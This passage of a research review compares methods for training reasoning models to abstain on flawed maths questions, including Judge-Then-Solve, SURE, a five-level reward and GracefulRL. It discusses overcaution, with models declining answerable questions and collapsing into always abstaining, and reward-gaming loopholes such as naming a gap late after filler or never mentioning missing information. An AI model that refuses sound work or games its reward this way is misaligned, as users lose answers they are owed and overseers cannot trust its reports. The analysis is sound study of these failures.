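| Format (0 or 1) | The verdict is in the right place, and the trace stops after "unanswerable" or continues after "answerable" |
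| Consistency (0 or 1) | The final response does what the verdict implies |
| Task (−1, 0 or 1) | 1 for abstaining on a flawed question or solving a sound one, −1 for abstaining on a sound one, 0 for any other answer |
| Length (−0.1 to 0.1) | Among failures only: shorter responses to flawed questions, longer responses to sound ones |

The task term counts only if the response has earned both the format and consistency points. The length term ranks failed responses within a batch. If three responses invent answers to flawed questions in 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, they receive +0.1, 0 and −0.1. A correct response gets no reward for being short, so the term doesn't push the model to rush a solution that is going well.

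The task term determines how sure the model should be before it abstains. Let *q* be the chance that the question is flawed, and *p* the chance that the model would answer correctly if the question is sound. Abstaining earns 1 with probability *q* and −1 otherwise, or 2*q* − 1 on average. Answering earns (1 − *q*) × *p*. Abstaining is better when

q > (1 + p) / (2 + p).

The threshold is 0.5 for a model that cannot solve the problem, about 0.66 (1.9 / 2.9) at *p* = 0.9, and 0.67 for a model that is certain to solve it. So this reward never favours abstaining just because a question is hard. The format and consistency points don't change the threshold, since a well-formed response earns them with either verdict.

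### What Judge-Then-Solve gained and lost

Each cell in the table gives the result before and after training.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the flaw, unanswerable questions | 45.3% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 72.9% |
| Abstained, unanswerable questions | 18.6% → 88.5% | 21.1% → 72.4% |
| Tokens, unanswerable questions | 2,606 → 349 | 2,839 → 343 |
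| Attempted, answerable questions | 100% → 92.4% | 100% → 94.7% |
| Correct, answerable questions | 91.8% → 86.8% | 97.5% → 93.4% |
| Tokens, answerable questions | 1,687 → 845 | 2,659 → 810 |

After training, the models almost never answered a question once they had noticed a flaw in it. Out of 1,000 unanswerable questions, the DeepSeek model did so on 2, down from 267, and the Qwen model on 5, down from 318. The format makes this fairly easy to achieve, because the model has to state a verdict on whether the question is flawed, and the reward then depends on whether its response follows that verdict.

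In the remaining failures, the model never noticed the flaw in the question. This happened on 113 of every 1,000 questions for the DeepSeek model and 271 for the Qwen model. The Qwen figure is almost the same as the 272 that Gu and colleagues got by adding one instruction to the prompt. Training made the DeepSeek model much better at finding gaps, but for the Qwen model it mainly enforced decisions that a prompt could already produce.

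The published fall in correctness, 5 points for the DeepSeek model and 4 for the Qwen model, probably understates the loss on answerable questions, because abstentions were set aside before correctness was judged. One intermediate model attempted 76.8 per cent of the answerable questions but had a "correct" rate of 89.0 per cent, which is possible only if declined questions don't count. On that reading, the trained DeepSeek model solved about 80 per cent of all answerable questions (92.4 per cent attempted × 86.8 per cent correct) and the Qwen model about 88 per cent, which are losses of 12 and 9 points. About 8 of the DeepSeek model's 12 points are questions it declined. The other 4 are extra wrong answers, perhaps because its reasoning traces on sound problems were half as long.

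If inventing an answer is as bad as losing a correct one, Judge-Then-Solve does more good than harm only when at least 14 to 15 per cent of questions are unanswerable. For the simple instruction, the threshold is 8 to 9 per cent.

The researchers also trained versions without some of the parts. Each cell gives the DeepSeek model's result and then the Qwen model's.

| Version | Abstained, unanswerable | Tokens, unanswerable | Attempted, answerable |
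|---|---|---|---|
| Length term, no verdict | 61.1% / 69.2% | 800 / 437 | 97.7% / 98.4% |
| Verdict, no length term | 79.7% / 67.7% | 522 / 694 | 94.1% / 95.9% |
| Verdict and length term | 88.5% / 72.4% | 349 / 343 | 92.4% / 94.7% |

The verdict raised the abstention rate by 27 points for the DeepSeek model but by only 3 for the Qwen model, which also attempted about 4 per cent fewer of the answerable questions. The supervised examples alone made both models too cautious. After that stage, the Qwen model declined 23 per cent of the answerable questions, and reinforcement learning reduced this to about 5 per cent.

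Gu and colleagues also argue that the training makes models more aware of uncertainty. The average entropy of tokens in responses to flawed questions rose from 0.36 to 0.63, and the high values clustered around words that named the missing facts. The clustering gives the claim some support, but the higher average is weak evidence. Long calculations consist largely of predictable tokens, so leaving them out would raise the average even if the model were no more aware of uncertainty.

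They trained each version once. The training problems were all mathematical but the test also covered other subjects, so the gains are not confined to the subject of the training data. (An appendix describes a small length term in their plain abstention-reward run too. The main text gives the reward without one, and the results list a run with the term separately, so the main text is probably right.)

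### Penalising only the text after the gap

A length penalty on the whole response also charges the model for working out that something is missing. The reward from Tsvilodub and colleagues, published in September 2026 and called SURE, tries to charge only for what comes afterwards. Let *n* be the number of sentences in the trace and *k* the position of the first sentence that says information is missing. The penalty is the share of the trace that follows, and the full reward is

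r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k) / n.

A response counts as correct if it abstains on an unanswerable question or gives the right answer to an answerable one. Suppose a model writes a 40-sentence trace about James's sprints, notes in the tenth sentence that the length is missing, and ends by abstaining. The penalty is 30/40 because 30 of the 40 sentences come after that point. Half the penalty is subtracted, so the reward is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. Stopping after 12 sentences would have raised the reward to about 0.92. If the model had written all 40 and answered "900 metres", the reward would have been 0.125.

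A model can raise this reward in two ways. It can write less after naming the gap, which is the aim, or it can keep the trace the same length and name the gap later, which is a loophole. A model that wrote 37 sentences of filler and mentioned the missing length in the 38th of 40 would earn 0.975, more than it would for stopping after 12. The models don't seem to have used the loophole. After training, the 4-billion-parameter models wrote shorter traces but first mentioned the gap in about the same place, and the 8-billion model first mentioned it earlier.

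The penalty can also reward models for not mentioning missing information. A judge model labels the sentences one at a time, but to save computation it reads only the first 1,000 tokens, and the penalty is zero if it finds no mention of missing information there. A trace that invents an answer without such a mention therefore earns 0.5, while one that notes the missing information, carries on and then invents an answer can earn as little as 0.125. As written, the formula also penalizes a model for briefly doubting a sound question. The higher abstention rates suggest that models didn't simply learn to avoid mentioning missing information, but the incentive remains. The judge also makes mistakes, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on about 700 hand-labelled sentences.

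The researchers compared SURE with two simpler rewards. One depends only on whether the response is right. The other subtracts 0.0001 for every token beyond the first 200 (512 for the 8-billion-parameter model). The table gives averages over four models.

| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
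| Right or wrong only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Right or wrong, minus length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

SURE shortened traces by 53 per cent on unanswerable questions and by 35 per cent on answerable ones. Before training, the models wrote 20 per cent more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and afterwards they wrote 14 per cent less. The plain length penalty saved far more tokens but reduced accuracy three times as much as SURE did.

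Tsvilodub and colleagues give two figures for the gain in abstention, an average of 14.7 per cent for SURE in the abstract and 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points, in the results. The second figure follows a sentence about all three rewards, so it is probably their average, and 14.7 points is probably the gain from SURE alone. The figures can't be the relative and absolute sizes of the same gain, because the models would then have abstained on 119 per cent of the questions before training.

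This reading implies that the simpler rewards taught more abstention than SURE did, and a separate breakdown supports it. On most kinds of unanswerable question from *AbstentionBench*, the 4-billion-parameter models abstained 69 per cent of the time before training, 77 per cent after SURE, and 84 to 85 per cent after the simpler rewards. On subjective questions and false premises, the rates were 46, 61 and 73 per cent. On the answerable questions matched to the first group, accuracy stayed at 72 per cent with SURE, but fell to 69 per cent with the reward for right responses and to 64 per cent with the length penalty. SURE therefore saved tokens without reducing accuracy on those questions, but it was not the strongest way to teach abstention.

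One set of results is hard to reconcile with the small loss of accuracy. It includes several models partway through SURE training, for comparison with length-penalty models that used the same amount of computing. In the three 4-billion-parameter models, these early versions got 92 to 95 per cent of the answerable grade-school problems right, while the finished versions got 72 to 76 per cent. Abstention rates rose or fell by less than 6 points. Either the rest of the training lowered accuracy on easy problems by about 20 points, or the two sets of figures come from different questions. The second explanation seems more likely, because the finished models trained with the simpler rewards have similarly low figures. If the later training did cause the drop, though, developers should stop training much earlier.

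The 4-billion-parameter SURE models still reasoned longer when the prompt stressed the task's importance, adding 354 tokens on unanswerable questions and 134 on answerable ones. The length-penalty models added only 103 and 91, respectively. The SURE models' flexibility is useful for hard problems, but it also means that they partly return to thinking longest about flawed questions when a user asks for care.

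SURE also leaves models declining many answerable questions. On 1,000 held-out questions, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared a Qwen3-4B model trained with SURE against the probe that Liu and colleagues use to interrupt a trace. The SURE model wrongly declined 18.4 per cent of the answerable questions, and the probe method 33.3 per cent. Abstention accuracy was 83.4 per cent for the SURE model, 79.2 per cent for the probe method and 79.4 per cent for the unmodified model, which already had a warning in its prompt. The probe therefore did not improve abstention accuracy in this test.

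The training mix may have contributed to the excess caution. About 60 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, and declining an answerable question was penalized no more than answering it wrongly. A model that couldn't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones would have received more reward by always abstaining than by always answering.

### Rewarding a question or a formula

These rewards don't depend on what an abstention contains, so "I don't know" earns as much as a request for the length of James's sprints. Tong and colleagues (August 2026) based their reward on their ranking of five types of response. A request for the missing fact earns 1, a conditional answer 0.6, a plain abstention 0.3, an answer based on a stated assumption −0.3, and an answer that invents the missing fact without saying so −1. They trained with PPO, which doesn't need a group of responses.

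To make the training questions, a language model broke a sound problem into its separate conditions and drew a graph of how they lead to the answer. The program then picked a condition on the path to the solution and damaged it by, for example, deleting a number or making a relationship vague. One original puzzle places five girls in a row, with Rekha between Shalini and Neetu, and includes enough other facts to show that Rekha is in the middle. In the altered version, Rekha is "sitting with" Shalini and Neetu, but the question is still who sits in the middle. An automatic filter, which agreed with human experts on 93 per cent of 556 problems, removed failed alterations. This produced 120,000 flawed questions. About 30 per cent of the problems in the main training runs were flawed.

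The researchers tested the models on 274 other questions from the same process, which three human experts had verified. The judge, GPT-5, sorted each response into one of the five types, which are worth 0 to 100 points. In each cell of the table, the first number is the average score on these questions and the second is accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Reward for correct answers only | Reward for correct answers and "I don't know" | Five-level reward |
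|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7 / 93.9% | 48.7 / 88.0% | 51.7 / 91.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3 / 94.8% | 49.4 / 89.7% | 57.2 / 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6.2 / 84.2% | 51.3 / 83.3% | 53.6 / 81.4% |

A model that replied "I don't know" to every flawed question would score 50, and one that always asked for the missing fact would score 100. The models that learned only to say "I don't know" scored close to 50. The five-level reward added between 2 and 8 points, which still left models far from routinely asking for the missing fact. GPT-5, without any such training, scored 20.

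During training, the models quickly began to refuse, and only gradually replaced some refusals with requests for information and conditional answers. This is expected, because the same refusal can fit any question, while a useful request has to name the right fact. On two outside sets of unanswerable problems, UMWP and SUM, the five-level models refused slightly less often than the "I don't know" models but scored higher. The five-level version of Qwen3-8B scored 51.5 on UMWP and 46.9 on SUM, compared with 45.7 and 43.0 for the "I don't know" version.

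In a smaller experiment with 10,000 training problems, Tong and colleagues varied only the share of flawed questions and found that it had a strong effect.

| Share of flawed training questions | Score on flawed questions | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

(AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong US school students.) Raising the share from 30 to 50 per cent gained 9 points on flawed questions but lost 8 on each of the sound tests. A 10 per cent share was enough for three of the four models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, but the models here learned much less from it, perhaps because asking a good question is harder to learn than a fixed phrase.

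These results have two limits. The reward and the benchmark use the same rubric, so a model that learned what the rubric favours would score well even if users didn't find its replies more helpful. The researchers also didn't report trace lengths, so the experiment shows nothing about excessive reasoning. A model could write 5,000 tokens before asking how long the sprints are and still get full marks.

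### Why a reward for abstaining can backfire

The rewards above depend on labels marking which training questions are flawed. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (October 2026) describes a method that doesn't need these labels. A correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0, and an abstention earns a fixed amount *c* between 0 and 1, whatever the question. This is meant to teach the model to abstain when its chance of success is below *c*.

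In practice, a model can end up abstaining on everything. Suppose that early in training it solves 10 per cent of the problems and *c* is 0.4. Abstaining then earns four times as much reward on average as trying, and "I don't know" is easy to write, so training quickly moves the model towards it. Once only 1 response in 1,000 is a real attempt, a group of eight responses will almost always contain eight abstentions with equal rewards. Equal rewards provide no signal for changing the model, so it keeps abstaining even if further practice would have taught it to solve many of the problems.

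The paper shows this with a short argument. Let *p_S*, *p_F* and *p_E* be the probabilities of success, abstention (the "fallback") and error on a question. The average reward is *p_S* + *c* × *p_F*. In this kind of model, a small change to the parameters changes *p_S* by an amount proportional to *p_S* itself, so when success is very rare, the update towards it is also very small. More generally, when one outcome dominates, the update shrinks in proportion to the combined probability of the other two.

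The proposed remedy, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log p_S + c × log(1 − p_E).

The logarithm removes this problem because a small change in log *p_S* equals the change in *p_S* divided by *p_S*. If *c* = 0.4 and a model that always avoids errors raises its success rate from 1 to 5 per cent, its average reward rises by only 0.024, from 0.406 to 0.43. The new quantity rises by nearly 1, from about −2.76 to −1.80. A model that never succeeds scores minus infinity on the new quantity.

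Suppose one response in a group of eight succeeds, three abstain and four are wrong, with *c* = 0.4. The mean under the ordinary reward is 0.275, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely, even though one response solved the problem. GracefulRL divides the credit for success among the successes and the credit for avoiding error among all the responses that avoided it. The success gets 0.6/1 + 0.4/4 = 0.7, each abstention gets 0.4/4 = 0.1, and each error gets 0. The mean is 0.125, so the abstentions are slightly below average and become less likely. If no response succeeds, both rules favour abstaining over being wrong.

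This protection has a price. Take a question on which the model succeeds with a fixed probability *p* whenever it tries. The ordinary reward favours always abstaining if *p* is below *c*. The new quantity is largest when the model tries on a share (1 − *c*) / (1 − *p*) of its attempts, which is 75 per cent at *c* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.2. So a model trained this way should keep guessing on some questions that it would do better to decline. (This is a calculation from the published formula, not a result in the paper, whose proofs also cover only the average update and not the noisy one from a few responses.)

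Collapse did occur in the experiments. In a maze task with a safe square that was easy to reach, GRPO and a similar algorithm taught a small network to go to the safe square every time, within a few training steps. With the similar algorithm, the network collapsed at every value of *c* from 0.3 up, and at 0.1 it almost stopped using the safe square. With *c* = 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model trained on mathematics also learned to abstain on every training problem. Trained with GracefulRL instead, it ended up solving 21 per cent and abstaining on 58 per cent.

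For the main result, the researchers trained one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on competition mathematics, using five values of *c*. A sentence in the prompt set the level of caution, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 points.

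Every AIME problem has an answer, so this test covers problems that are too hard for the model, not ill-posed ones. A larger model could solve many of the problems this one left unanswered.

The test closest to missing premises is *AbstentionBench*, which the model had not seen in training. The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are justified. The model's score rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for Alibaba's instruct model of the same size. Since the training problems were ordinary mathematics with known answers, this suggests that caution carries over to other subjects. The increase could also come from abstaining indiscriminately, because a model that always abstained would score 0.67 on a set with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

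### What the abstentions cost

The four methods are hard to rank because their tests used different models, questions and measures. The table lists the main differences. The AIME figure is calculated from the published error and success rates.

| Method | Model sizes (parameters) | Answerable questions declined | Training data against test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-Then-Solve (Gu and colleagues) | 14 and 30 billion | 7.6% and 5.3% | Missing-premise mathematics in both, plus four test sets from *AbstentionBench* |
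| SURE (Tsvilodub and colleagues) | 4 and 8 billion | 18.4% (one model) | Different questions from the same benchmarks |
| Five-level reward (Tong and colleagues) | 8 and 14 billion | Not reported | Same generating process and rubric, plus two outside test sets |
| GracefulRL | 1.7 and 4 billion | At least 73% of AIME problems at the most cautious setting | Ordinary mathematics in training, *AbstentionBench* only in testing |

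The share of questions a model declines can mislead unless the difficulty of the questions is also reported. The GracefulRL model declined almost three-quarters of the AIME problems, but this replaced about 23 wrong answers for every correct one it lost. Judge-Then-Solve declined far fewer, but the base models had been solving more than 90 per cent of those questions, so most of the refusals replaced a correct answer. The right amount of caution depends on what users ask, because refusals lose many correct answers on grade-school arithmetic but very few on olympiad problems far beyond the model's ability.

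Overlap between training and test data probably inflates some of the results. Tsvilodub and colleagues kept training and test questions separate, but a model could still learn how a benchmark's makers tend to write unanswerable questions. The same applies to the 274 questions from Tong and colleagues. When they trained on SUM problems instead of their own, the score on those questions fell from 51.7 to 47.4, and part of that gap may be because the same process produced their training and test questions. GracefulRL has the least overlap. Judge-Then-Solve has somewhat more, though some of its test subjects were new to the models.

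These experiments are also limited to models with at most 30 billion parameters. The 30-billion Qwen model learned less from the verdict format than the 14-billion DeepSeek model did. With only two models, from different families, the difference could be due to size, earlier training or chance. Gu and colleagues trained each model in about 8 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, so the training itself is inexpensive for a company that builds such models.
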